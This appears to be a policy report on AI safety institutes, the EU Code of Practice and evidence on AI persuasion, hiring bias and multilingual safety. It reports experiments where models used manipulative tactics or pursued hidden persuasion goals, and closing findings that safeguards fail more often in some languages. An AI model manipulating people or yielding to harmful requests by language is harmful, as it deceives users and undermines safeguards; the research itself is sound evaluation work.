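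The Challenge included only one test of general language models, and the findings came out eight months after the project ended. Coefficient published a free toolkit so that others could run such tests, and hoped to turn it into a commercial service. The department did not announce a second round or name a successor. Sophie Carr, the chief executive of Bays Consulting, wrote of "a pressing need for standardised oversight".

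Ministers have since relied mainly on assurance and existing law. In July, Clark (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) told Parliament that the Challenge had recently ended and described it as part of the department's work on assurance. In November, Narayan (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) wrote that the government was supporting regulators in "identifying and addressing bias". When a member asked on 4 December about legislating against bias designed into chatbots such as ChatGPT and Grok, Narayan (2025, *Artificial Intelligence*) replied that data protection and equality law already applied.

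Both regulators that took part in the Challenge, the Equality and Human Rights Commission and the Information Commissioner's Office, say their work on AI continues. Neither described a programme for testing new frontier models.

In a late 2025 answer in the UK Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence*, the government cited the finished Challenge as its response to algorithmic bias and said AISI's work on model safeguards complemented it. But AISI's safeguard tests do not measure whether a model treats people equally.

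Existing law might still be enough if people used it. Hansard's *AI Safety* (2025) records a Commons debate on 10 December in which the minister argued for regulating most AI at the point of use. He said equality and data protection laws prevent discrimination when software decides who gets a job or a loan. Sarah Russell, an MP and specialist equality lawyer, replied that she knew of no British cases on the kind of algorithmic bias she had in mind. The more likely explanation is that few rejected applicants suspect the software, though employers may be behaving well.

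### What AISI dropped, kept and added

The table compares the 2023 plan with AISI's published record since February 2025.

| Subject | In the 2023 plan | Since the renaming | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biased outputs, systemic discrimination | Yes | Ruled out by ministers; no published test found | Dropped, in practice by 2024 |
| Tools for finding bias in training data | As a possible project | Nothing found | Dropped, or never started |
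| Privacy harms | Yes | One international exercise that included leaks of sensitive information | Barely kept |
| Manipulation and persuasion | Yes | Large experiments | Kept and expanded |
| Democracy and trust in institutions | Yes | A study of voters and chatbots | Kept |
| Psychological impacts | Yes | Emotional dependence is a priority | Kept |
| Loss of control | Yes | New work on control, and a fund for alignment research | Kept and expanded |
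| Cyber, chemistry and biology | Yes | Regular tests | Kept and expanded |
| Crime | Partly | New team; work on fraud and abuse images | Expanded |
| Overreliance, financial stability, work | No | Studies and grants | Added |

The renaming therefore removed one important subject from AISI's mandate but hardly narrowed its published work. Birtwistle was right that the government had withdrawn a promise, and the department's replacement programme lasted only a few more weeks. But supporters of the change can fairly say that AISI had already stopped publishing on bias under its old name, and that a different government was in office for the first few months after it stopped.

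The withdrawal still had consequences. In February 2024 AISI intended to expand its work on societal impacts, with bias as the starting point. It could have returned to bias when it had more staff, but after February 2025 its researchers would have had to go against a minister's written instruction.

Some of the change may be invisible from outside. AISI has said since 2024 that it publishes only a selection of its results and keeps its methods confidential. Its posts do not give each team's headcount or budget, so they do not show whether the renaming moved staff from one subject to another. AISI may also have run bias tests between 2024 and 2025 that it never published. If so, the renaming ended more work than the public record suggests.

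The American renaming of June 2025 narrowed the institute's stated remit more than the British one did. Loss of control was not on CAISI's new task list, but Kyle's letter kept it in AISI's remit. Kyle also distanced AISI from disputes about speech, while the White House wanted CAISI to look for Communist Party talking points in Chinese models. The two institutes continued to test models together after both changes. They had jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and in July 2026 they published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking skills.

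## Whether manipulation and harm to democratic processes can be tested in a model

Every signatory of the Code has to assess harmful manipulation, the strategic distortion of what large populations or high-stakes decision-makers believe or do. The closest topic in CAISI's published instructions is "malign foreign influence" in adversaries' systems. AISI has run a large programme of experiments on manipulation, with nearly 100,000 participants according to Gausen's talk on the team's findings, *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans*. Most of the experiments measure how far a conversation moves one person's opinion, and several more things have to happen before such a change distorts an election.

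### How persuasive the models are

AISI's largest persuasion study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, appeared in the journal *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) recruited 76,977 British adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, had a typed conversation with one of 19 models, and rated the statement again. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a set position on one of 707 issues, using one of eight strategies such as storytelling or presenting evidence. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

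The persuasive effect was the difference between the average final ratings of these participants and those of a control group that had no persuasive conversation. If the persuaded group ends at 60 and the control group at 50, the effect is ten points. Everyone may have moved a little, so this does not mean that one person in ten changed sides. The average effect across the conditions was 9.4 points. Talking to GPT-4o moved people about 41 percent more than reading a 200-word message it had written.

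Larger models were modestly more persuasive, with ten times as much training compute adding about 1.6 points. Post-training, the further training that turns a raw model into a finished assistant, mattered more. Two versions of GPT-4o, from August 2024 and March 2025, differed by 3.5 points, slightly more than the expected gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. A regulator who tests a model only once, before release, could therefore miss a large change from a later update.

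The team also tried to make models more persuasive. It used 56,283 earlier conversations to train a second model to predict which reply would shift a person's opinion most. The first model then wrote at least 12 possible replies at each turn and sent the one predicted to be most persuasive. This increased the opinion shift produced by Llama 3.1 8B, a model small enough to run on a laptop, from about 6 points to about 9, roughly level with the older GPT-4o.

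The Code's drafters wanted systemic risks to be specific to the most advanced models, and persuasion only partly meets that criterion. Llama 3.1 8B took about 7.5 × 10^23 operations to train, a thirteenth of the AI Act's threshold, yet it was fairly persuasive unaided. Its gain from 6 points to 9, however, depended on a frontier model, a modified GPT-4o that chose its replies.

Telling the model to use facts and evidence was the most effective of the eight strategies. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for simply telling the model to be persuasive. Giving the model personal information about the participant, known as "microtargeting", added less than half a point.

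The gains came with a loss of accuracy. An AI model with web search rated 466,769 claims from the conversations and found 81 percent of them accurate. Professional fact-checkers who rated a sample largely agreed with it. For the newer GPT-4o, 62 percent of claims were accurate when it was instructed to use facts, compared with 78 percent under other strategies. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and prompt would have an effect of 15.9 points, with almost 30 percent of its claims inaccurate.

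The false claims were probably a by-product. When the team told a large Llama model to invent information, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model may run out of reliable claims as it packs more into a conversation.

### What voters learn, and how attached users become

People also consult chatbots that nobody has told to persuade them. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (Luettgau, Kirk and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 2,499 eligible voters just after Britain's general election of July 2024. About a third of chatbot users, or up to 13 percent of all eligible voters, had used one in the week before the election to look up something relevant to their choice. That figure is uncertain, because only 9 percent named chatbots when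 asked where they had got political information over the previous four weeks, while 54 percent named television.

The same AISI team then ran trials with 2,858 people, who researched two of four political topics using either a chatbot or a search engine. Both groups came to believe true statements more and false ones less, by almost the same amount. In a second trial, telling GPT-4o to be persuasive or to agree with the user made no difference.

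These participants looked up facts for themselves, while those in the Science study spent several minutes with a model that argued for a policy. This difference may explain why the results seem to contradict each other. The UK AI Security Institute's *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?* concludes that fears about chatbots and elections "may be somewhat exaggerated". The trials support this for ordinary questions to mainstream assistants, but they did not include models with a known political slant. UK AISI also acknowledges in its Trends Report that other studies have found more misinformation.

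AISI's work on emotional dependence followed people for longer. For *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), Kirk, Davidson and colleagues made five versions of one Llama model, from cold and formal to very warm, by directly adjusting its internal activity. They assigned 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had a single conversation.

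At first, participants found the warmer versions more engaging by 11 points on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference had shrunk to 4 points. Participants' sadness when conversations ended grew over the month, and grew faster with the warmer versions. About 23 percent of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. The warmer versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

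A third of the participants in the four-week trial had used AI for companionship or emotional support in the previous year. Some users depend on it heavily. When the companion service Character.AI had an outage in June 2025, posts on a forum for its users rose to more than 30 times the usual rate, and many described symptoms of withdrawal.

These results are most relevant to public mental health, which is not one of the Code's four specified risks. They also show a weakness in persuasion tests, most of which use a single session. Kirk and colleagues would have missed the growing attachment if they had stopped after the first day.

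### Signatures, donations and manipulative tactics

The Code's definition covers behaviour as well as beliefs, and three large experiments in 2026 measured what people did after talking to a model. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had models ask 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions with their names and email addresses. The conversations raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one study and 19.7 in the other.

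The correlation between a condition's effect on opinions and its effect on signatures was close to zero. Presenting facts about the issue was the most effective way to change opinions, but the least effective of eight strategies for getting people to sign. The extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported the cause. A provider that tests only for changes of opinion could therefore miss a model that is good at mobilising supporters, which may matter more in an election with low turnout.

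AISI researchers also compared models with skilled human persuaders. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) report that AI moved opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters who had chosen the issues and prepared for hours. Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 percent supported it after talking to AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to humans, depending on the group of persuaders. AI also raised more money for Save the Children than professional fundraisers did.

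The models' advantage over the debaters came largely from speed and volume. The debaters took a minute and a half to write a message of about 54 words, while the models wrote about 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited a model to human length and speed, it did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Shorter, slower answers might therefore work as a safeguard, and a provider could test that before release.

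A test that measures only whether people change their opinions cannot distinguish manipulation from persuasion with good evidence. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish them in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. They work at Google DeepMind and tested the company's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. One group talked to a model instructed to use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or false urgency. A second group talked to a model with a hidden goal but no such instructions, and a control group read one-sided information cards. The topics were public policy, investment and health supplements.

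In the policy conversations, the model used at least one manipulative tactic in 30.3 percent of its replies when told to do so, and in 8.8 percent when not. The two versions changed people's beliefs about equally often, and both did so more often than the cards. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change. On this evidence, counting tactics in a transcript is a poor guide to whether the manipulation works, though it is much cheaper than recruiting thousands of people.

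The model's effects also varied by subject. They were strongest on investment decisions and weakest on health, so a test on one subject cannot replace tests on others. This supports Hugging Face's complaint that manipulation depends on context, but it does not show that manipulation cannot be measured, since the researchers were able to measure these differences.

Academic researchers can also run the same test on competing products. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports an August 2025 experiment that randomly assigned people to Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 or Grok 4, with immigration or the minimum wage as the topic. This design gives a regulator a comparison of named models, which AISI's Trends Report does not.

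A randomized trial of this kind identifies the effect of being given a particular chatbot, but not the effect of any particular thing it wrote. *What is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?* (2026) points out that participants shape their own conversations. A therapist and an internet troll, for example, will have very different exchanges with the same rude chatbot.

### How developers treat manipulation

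In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from its main safety framework, the *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which now tracks three other areas of capability that could cause severe harm. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says the company would instead address persuasion through measures including its published rules for model behaviour, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. Rules and investigations may well catch abuse, but they do not measure how persuasive a new model is before its release.

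A second OpenAI document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, does cover manipulation. It follows the stages of the Code closely and sets risk tiers for harmful manipulation and the other three specified risks, but no others. OpenAI has signed the Code, which probably explains why it has tiers for a risk that its own separate framework leaves out. If so, putting a risk on the compulsory list changes what a developer does, and the demotion of discrimination mattered for the same reason.

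Google DeepMind covers manipulation in its safety framework. Akbulut and colleagues' first results appeared in the company's framework report on Gemini 3 Pro and in the model's public documentation. The framework sets critical capability levels, which are thresholds that call for stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind (2025) says it applies some mitigations before a model reaches these levels. In April 2026 the company added another kind of level to track capabilities in certain domains.

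### From one conversation to an electorate

Testing a model before release can cover some of the steps between a persuasive conversation and the distortion of a population's beliefs, but others require monitoring platforms and elections.

| Step | What a model test can measure | What needs observation |
|---|---|---|
| Persuasive power | Change in opinion or behaviour among volunteers | Effects on people who would not volunteer |
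| Manipulative tactics | How often a model uses them, with and without instructions | Whether campaigns or governments deploy them |
| Persistence | Effects weeks or months later, mostly too late for a release decision | Whether the effect lasts until people vote |
| Competing messages | The result when two models argue opposite sides | What voters actually hear from each side |
| Willingness to engage | Very little, since participants are paid | How long people talk politics with AI by choice |
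| Reach | Nothing | How many voters a persuasive system contacts |

**Reach and persistence.** A rough calculation shows how much these matter. Ignoring rival messages, the average shift across an electorate is

share of voters reached × shift per person × share of the shift that lasts

In September 2026, the AISI researchers followed up with people from their contests between AI and human persuaders. After five to ten months, an initial shift of 12.9 points had shrunk to 1.9, about 15 percent of the original. If a persuasive chatbot reached 13 percent of voters, the highest estimate for election-related use in Britain, the average shift across all voters would be 0.13 × 12.9 ≈ 1.7 points at first and 0.13 × 12.9 × 0.15 ≈ 0.25 points months later.

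Even the smaller figure is a high estimate, because it assumes that all those voters encountered a system arguing for the same side. But a campaign could concentrate on the last days before a vote, when the effect would have less time to fade. In the Science study, about 40 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after a month. A small shift could decide a close election, though a point on an opinion scale is not the same as a percentage point of the vote.

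Opinions of candidates may also be harder to move than opinions on policy. In a separate study in *Nature*, chatbots campaigned for either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. After about six minutes, the pro-Harris chatbot had moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards Harris (Bailey and Torres, 2025, *AI Chatbots Are Reshaping Political Persuasion*).

AISI's main experiments compare a persuasive conversation with a neutral one or none, but voters in an election hear from several sides. If rival campaigns used equally good systems, some of their effects would presumably cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that the companies supplying the models would still gain influence by deciding which positions their models will argue for. A laboratory could test directly which positions a model will argue for by asking it to defend each party's programme and recording when it refuses.

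**Willingness to engage.** Participants in the same experiments were paid, and their median conversation lasted 14 minutes. Outside surveys, people mostly use AI for more practical political tasks. *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence* (2026) examined real conversations and found that information seeking, writing and document processing made up 89.5 percent of users' political messages. Many of these messages concerned public services, courts and taxes. ISD, a research group that studies online manipulation, notes that in surveys only a small share of American voters say they knowingly use chatbots for political information, but it expects that share to grow.

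The word "knowingly" matters because a campaign or a foreign government could put a chatbot behind an ordinary social media account. AISI wrote in December 2025 that there was little evidence of malicious persuasion by AI at scale. That is reassuring about the recent past, but laboratory tests cannot show whether it is still true. Platforms would have to look for such accounts and report what they find.

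Chatbots can also misinform voters without anyone intending it. A tester can put thousands of factual questions to a model before release, but the answers may depend on who asks. Researchers at MIT have been collecting chatbots' answers to voters during the 2026 American elections. Hsu reported in *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections. The Answers Can Vary by User* that the researchers thought it was too early to draw firm conclusions about bias or accuracy.

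The experiments recruited members of the public, not people who make high-stakes decisions. Nobody knows whether a minister with expert advisers would be harder to persuade than a survey participant, or easier because the minister is short of time. Testing this would take far fewer people, but they would be much harder to recruit.

### Voters in 27 countries

Almost all of AISI's evidence comes from British adults talking in English about British politics. The Nature study was a little broader, covering elections in the United States, Canada and Poland, according to SiliconANGLE's *Studies find AI chatbots have the persuasive power to change political opinions* (2025). Of these countries, only Poland is in the European Union.

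Akbulut and colleagues provide the best evidence on whether results from one country apply in another. Participants in India responded differently from those in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed in only 5 of 14. Britain and the United States share a language and much of their media, so results may not carry over as well between countries such as Romania and Denmark, which have less in common and differ in their parties, broadcasters and levels of trust in government.

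The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has started testing in more languages on a related question, whether AI systems admit to being AI when asked. Its RealityTest, released in June 2026, covers five languages. Persuasion takes more work to test, because each country needs its own issues and participants as well as a translation. AISI needed tens of thousands of people to compare models and persuasion strategies in Britain. A provider could run smaller studies in a few contrasting EU countries, enough to find out whether the British figures are badly wrong there.

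## Whether discrimination and other rights harms can be tested in a model

Testing a model for bias is much cheaper than testing it for persuasion, because it needs no human participants. A tester can submit the same job application twice, change only the name, and compare the answers. People disagree about what the result means. Some argue that discrimination happens when an employer or a bank uses a product, so the rules on AI systems, equality, data protection and platforms should deal with it. Others reply that a bias in one widely used model spreads to every product built on it, which is what the AI Act means by a risk that can be "propagated at scale across the value chain".

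### Bias in the model and bias in its use

The Code's drafters took the first view when they moved rights risks off the compulsory list. According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, they reasoned that developers have no direct knowledge of many of the ways others use a general-purpose model, so the companies that build applications should be responsible for uses that infringe rights.

Hiring software gives this view some support. The screening process in *Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (2025) masks personal information and standardises each CV before a model sees it. If the masking works, a model that prefers certain names can't act on that preference because it can't see the names. Conversely, an employer could instruct a model with no such preference to mark down career breaks, and end up rejecting more mothers.

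*Disclosure and Evaluation as Fairness Interventions for General-Purpose AI* (2025) distinguishes between fairness at the level of the model, the system and society. It concludes that checking a model's outputs is not enough, because their effect also depends on how people and organisations act on them. But it also notes that model tests can reveal disparities that come from training data and design, and that a recruitment firm that licenses a model can't easily correct these disparities.

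CDT also pointed out that under the third draft, developers had to document how they looked for bias in their data sources but did not have to share this information with downstream companies. The Act's duty to examine data for bias applies to a model's developer only if it also provides the high-risk system. A recruitment firm could therefore be responsible for a bias without knowing where it came from.

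Discrimination law can sometimes reach companies other than the employer. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) reports that in June 2026 a federal judge in California ruled that Workday, which sells screening software, must face class-action claims that its algorithms discriminated against Black applicants, women and older workers. The case is a point in favour of relying on existing law, although it was brought under American law against the seller of a system, and only after the alleged harm.

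Some privacy harms are easier to test for in a model than hiring bias is. If a model has memorised someone's home address from its training data, the address is in every product that uses the model, and a tester can try to extract it. But no test of the model would predict an employer using it to read staff emails, because that intrusion comes entirely from how the model is used.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs of CVs

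Gao and colleagues adapted a method that economists have long used to test human recruiters. They took about 6,000 real American job postings and invented pairs of candidates who were identical except for their names, one distinctively Black and the other distinctively White. They gave 24,024 pairs to each of 14 models, which had to answer yes or no to whether each candidate should get a telephone interview.

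GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, gave both candidates the same answer in about 94 percent of pairs. In 953 pairs it accepted only the White-named candidate, and in 443 only the Black-named one. The gap in interview rates is therefore

(953 − 443) / 24,024 ≈ 2.1 percentage points

That is slightly more than the 1.6 points that an earlier field experiment found among large American employers.

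Of the 13 later models, nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no significant gap between Black and White names. Most of the later models also favoured women, while GPT-3.5-turbo had favoured men. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or sex. Gao and colleagues suspect that changes in post-training caused the reversal, and they consider a preference in either direction unfair.

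A regulator that relied on the 2023 result would be wrong about the direction of the bias in most of these models, which is a good reason to test each new model. But the study also helps a provider argue that it can drop discrimination under the Code because discrimination is not specific to advanced capabilities. The largest racial gap came from Llama 3.1 8B, which is far below the Act's compute threshold. The larger Llama 3.3 70B favoured women but had no significant racial gap.

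The study used American names and a single set of instructions, and it switched off step-by-step reasoning in OpenAI's newer models. Its results cannot show how a model treats Turkish names in the Netherlands. Other American audits have reached different results. *Can AI Judge You?* (2026) cites a large experiment in which several models gave higher scores to female names but lower scores to names of Black men.

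The same paper describes problems with the method. Small changes in wording alter a model's answers, and a model comparing two CVs side by side may choose one because of its position. In one audit of hiring, lending and triage decisions, ties and the influence of presentation order were comparable to the demographic effects the researchers wanted to measure. Testers can reduce these problems by using several wordings and presenting each pair in both orders, as long as they report how much the results vary.

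The choice of test also matters. *Are Bias Evaluation Methods Biased?* (2025) compared three common methods and concluded that they may themselves be biased. According to *Rethinking Fairness Metrics for Multi-Class and Multi-Group Assessment* (2026), the AI Act leaves the choice of measure to providers, standards bodies and, in the end, the interpretation of EU discrimination law.

### How a one-point gap becomes 34,000 interviews

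In a hypothetical example, a model scores job applications from 0 to 100. Otherwise identical applications average 70 points with names from group A and 69 with names from group B. Scores in both groups follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, so the one-point gap is small compared with the spread within each group. Employers invite everyone who scores above a cutoff.

| Cutoff | Group A invited | Group B invited | B's rate as a share of A's | Interviews lost per million group B applications |
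|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 30.9% | 27.4% | 89% | about 34,000 |
| 90 | 2.28% | 1.79% | 79% | about 4,900 |

At the lower cutoff, a firm with 200 applicants from group B would invite about 55 of them, compared with about 62 without the gap. Chance alone could easily produce a difference of that size, so the firm and the applicants would probably not notice the bias. Someone could detect it only by pooling results from many employers or testing the model directly. This is a strong argument for testing the model, because there may be nobody further down the value chain with enough cases to see the problem.

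The two rows also show why a model test cannot settle whether a particular employer discriminates. As a rule of thumb, American regulators treat a group's selection rate as a warning sign if it is below four-fifths of the most successful group's rate. This model would pass with a cutoff of 75 and fail with a cutoff of 90, and the employer chooses the cutoff. The tester also doesn't know whether the employer's software hides names, what instructions the model is given, or whether a person reviews the rejections.

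A test that changes only names also misses discrimination based on other details in a CV. *Rethinking Fairness Metrics* notes that algorithmic discrimination typically works through proxies, meaning characteristics that tend to go with membership of a group. For example, a postcode can stand in for ethnicity. If the model marked down everyone from a particular district, the test would not detect it, because the paired CVs have the same postcode. Testers would have to vary such details separately, or examine the system's decisions about real applicants.

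### What the public benchmarks cover

*COMPL-AI Framework* (2024) was an early attempt, in October 2024, to turn the AI Act into a set of tests. It translated the Act's requirements into technical ones and ran existing benchmarks on 12 language models. *AI Benchmarks and Datasets for LLM Evaluation* (2024) counts about 27 benchmarks and reports that no model met all the requirements. The project also found serious shortcomings in the benchmarks. Its results, now mainly of historical interest, are organised around the EU's principles for trustworthy AI, since the Code had no first draft yet and therefore no list of systemic risks.

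*Bench-2-CoP* classified the 194,955 questions by which of the Code's capabilities and propensities each one tested. The questions came from five of the benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google used, according to their public documents, and from a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam. Experts labelled a sample of 597. The researchers then had a language model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, label the whole collection, after checking that it agreed well with the experts.

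The table shows selected results. The last column averages the shares from each of the six benchmarks, so that a very large benchmark does not dominate. A question can count towards more than one category.

| Category in the Code | Questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Tendency to invent facts | 104,640 | 61.6% |
| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 31.2% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 17.2% |
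| Manipulation, persuasion or deception | 642 | 0.9% |
| Offensive cyber capabilities | 31 | 0.02% |
| CBRN capabilities | 17 | 0.004% |
| Autonomy | 5 | 0.002% |
| Evading oversight, self-replication, AI research | 0 | 0% |

The totals show nearly the reverse of the pattern in government testing, but they overstate the coverage of bias. Almost all of that coverage comes from BBQ, and fewer than 2 percent of the questions in the other five benchmarks concern bias. A typical BBQ question describes a situation too briefly to support an answer. It might mention an old man and a young man in a phone shop and ask which was confused by the phones. A model that picks the old man is relying on a stereotype. BBQ covers nine characteristics from a mainly Western point of view, and it doesn't test decisions such as whom to interview.

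The figures for invented facts and reliability are also inflated. Most of the questions on invented facts come from MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects. The researchers counted any wrong factual answer to these questions as an invention, so getting a date wrong would count the same as fabricating a court case.

The tiny figures for weapons and hacking are partly due to which tests the researchers selected. The researchers list SecureBio's biology tests among those that OpenAI and Anthropic reported using, but did not include them in the six. They also left out confidential evaluations by outside specialists. The study therefore shows that popular general benchmarks provide little information about dangerous capabilities, not that nobody tests for them.

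The researchers also grouped the categories under the four specified risks. Harmful manipulation appears to account for 88.2 percent of all questions, because bias and invented facts count as components of it, but a question about stereotypes in a phone shop does not show that a model can sway an electorate. Loss of control accounts for 0.4 percent, and most of those questions test knowledge of ethical theories. Privacy has no category because the study classified capabilities and propensities, while the Code lists privacy as a possible harm.

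A 2026 successor, *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues), graded 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 public benchmarks. It sorted the items under only the four specified risks, so its public dashboard has no score for discrimination or privacy. The Code's compulsory list seems to influence what independent researchers measure as well as what companies do.

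The method Emmerson and colleagues used would still be useful for testing bias. They reworded each item and placed it in a simulated workplace with background documents. When they counted only a model's worst response to each item, scores were about 15 to 37 points lower than the average. A bias test with a single fixed prompt could hide a similar weakness. However, rewriting an item can change what it tests. A human reviewer judged that 83 percent of a sample of rewritten items still tested the same harm, but only 67 percent of those on manipulation did.

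### What developers publish about rights risks

*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* observes that the Code's four specified risks contain almost no reference to fundamental rights. The available company documents have a similar emphasis. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets tiers only for those four risks. It serves both as the summary that the Code requires and as the company's framework under a Californian law on catastrophic risks. A company that writes one document for both laws has an obvious reason to concentrate on the risks that both cover, which do not include everyday discrimination.

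When Anthropic explained its support for the Code, it wrote that the required frameworks would build on its own Responsible Scaling Policy, and it singled out CBRN among catastrophic risks. It has also published a *Frontier Compliance Framework* for the Californian law. But Anthropic and OpenAI were also the only two of the five developers in *Bench-2-CoP* whose public documents reported results on BBQ, a bias benchmark. A published score doesn't commit a company to act if the next model does worse, whereas the Code requires the company to set acceptance criteria for any risk it identifies as systemic.

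Only the AI Office receives the full model reports, so outsiders cannot tell whether any provider has considered discrimination under the Code and then dropped it. Brando Benifei told the reporter Andrews that negotiators had secured important provisions on fundamental rights in the final text, and that its credibility now depended on the AI Office's oversight. That oversight would have to include asking any provider that left out discrimination why it did so.

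### The delay to the rules on high-risk systems

When the drafters wrote in March 2025 that other laws would deal better with rights risks, the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 to postpone them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) gives the new date as 2 December 2027 for systems in listed fields, including employment, education and credit assessment. For AI in products already covered by certain EU safety laws, the date is 2 August 2028.

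Some recruitment tools will be exempt from the rules for longer. A company that lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the deadline can keep selling the same type and model without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. The recital explaining this grace period does not specify whether replacing the underlying language model counts as such a change, though a replacement could easily reverse the direction of a bias, as happened between generations of OpenAI's models.

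Equality and data protection law still apply, but the part of the AI Act that requires providers of recruitment systems to look for bias in advance will not start until December 2027, 16 months later than planned. During the delay, the AI Office can already enforce the duties on the models inside those systems. The drafters' case for leaving discrimination to other rules is therefore weaker than when they made it, at least until the requirement starts. The amendment's recitals also state that harmful bias can arise in models as well as in high-risk systems.

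## Whether English-language results hold in other European languages

Governments and academics mostly test frontier models in English. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) puts the number of people in the EU whose first language is English at 9.2 million, less than 3 percent of the population.

English test results can mislead about other languages in three ways. A model may be less capable in Estonian and give worse medical advice. Its safeguards may be weaker in Estonian, so that it answers a harmful request it would refuse in English. Its tendencies may also differ, for example in how often it shows bias, states falsehoods or tries to persuade. These differences can have opposite effects on risk, since a model that writes poor Maltese may be less useful to a criminal using Maltese but also less likely to refuse.

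### What models can do in other languages

Models usually perform worse outside English, and how much worse depends heavily on the language. *EVA-Bench Goes Multilingual* (Bogavelli, 2026) reports a test of voice agents, which handle spoken requests such as customer service calls. Six systems worked through 213 business scenarios in nine languages, according to Le Fil IA's *EVA-Bench devient multilingue* (2026). Their accuracy on the first attempt averaged 17 percentage points lower than in English, with a gap of 6 points in German and 35 in Japanese. Some of the loss may come from mishearing the caller, which would not affect a typed conversation.

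Smaller EU languages have their own tests, but the results can't always be compared with English ones. *Estonian Native Large Language Model Benchmark* (2025) covers 6 base models and 26 chat models on seven datasets in Estonian, which has about a million native speakers. Tasks written for Estonian avoid translation errors, but they have no exact English equivalents, so their scores can't be used to measure how much worse a model performs in Estonian than in English.

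*MELABenchv1* (2025) tests models in Maltese and compares English instructions with Maltese ones. When the prompt included no worked example, English instructions led to better results on six of one set of eight scores, by up to 5.8 points. With one example, no gap exceeded 2 points. A tester could therefore mistake the effect of a badly posed question for a lack of ability.

A chatbot can write fluently in a language despite a weak command of it, so an official learns little about how well it handles Latvian by reading a few smooth paragraphs. *M-GATE* (2026) tested models in 30 languages on translation and on spotting grammatical errors. Many that translated competently performed close to chance when judging whether a sentence was grammatical.

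### Safeguards in European languages

*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) introduces a test of refusals in 12 official EU languages, with 1,400 harmful prompts per language spread evenly over 14 categories of harm. Two automatic classifiers judged whether each answer was unsafe, and a third model settled disagreements. The table shows the share of unsafe answers from two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 in eight of the languages.

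| Language | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.60% | 3.29% |
| German | 0.65% | 0.36% |
| French | 1.55% | 0.93% |
| Polish | 2.25% | 3.29% |
| Czech | 12.95% | 2.79% |
| Lithuanian | 15.40% | 4.93% |
| Slovenian | 33.65% | 7.43% |
| Latvian | 34.55% | 5.64% |

The small model gave unsafe answers almost 60 times as often in Latvian as in English. The larger model gave them less than twice as often in Latvian as in English, and was safer in German, French and Czech than in English. These figures show how widely safeguards can differ between languages, but both models date from 2024, so the gap may be different in current frontier models. Language models wrote the prompts separately in each language, so some of the gap may come from prompts that were harsher or clearer in one language than in another.

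Krasnodębska and colleagues also started from versions of both models with the refusals removed, and retrained them on examples of good refusals. When trained only on English examples, the larger model still gave unsafe answers to 9.1 percent of prompts in the six lower-resource languages, those with less text available for training. Training on examples in all 12 languages reduced this to 0.8 percent. The smaller model did slightly better with English alone than with all 12 languages, even though the multilingual set had 12 times as many examples. A developer therefore can't safely predict how its safety training will work in each language and would have to measure it.

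Kanepajs and colleagues also found mixed results in 2024, when they tested five leading models in all 24 official EU languages. GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2 accepted more harmful requests in languages with less text online. The other three models, from Anthropic, Google and Meta, showed no significant pattern.

Some models' safety guardrails fail most often in English. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang, Patel and colleagues (2026) collected 1.9 million answers from 61 model configurations in ten languages, of which only English and Italian are official in the EU. In 22 configurations, the failure rate was highest in English. Averaged over its configurations, xAI's Grok failed on 22.0 percent of harmful prompts in English and 12.3 percent in Bengali. The researchers found that poorer comprehension of the other languages explained very little of the difference.

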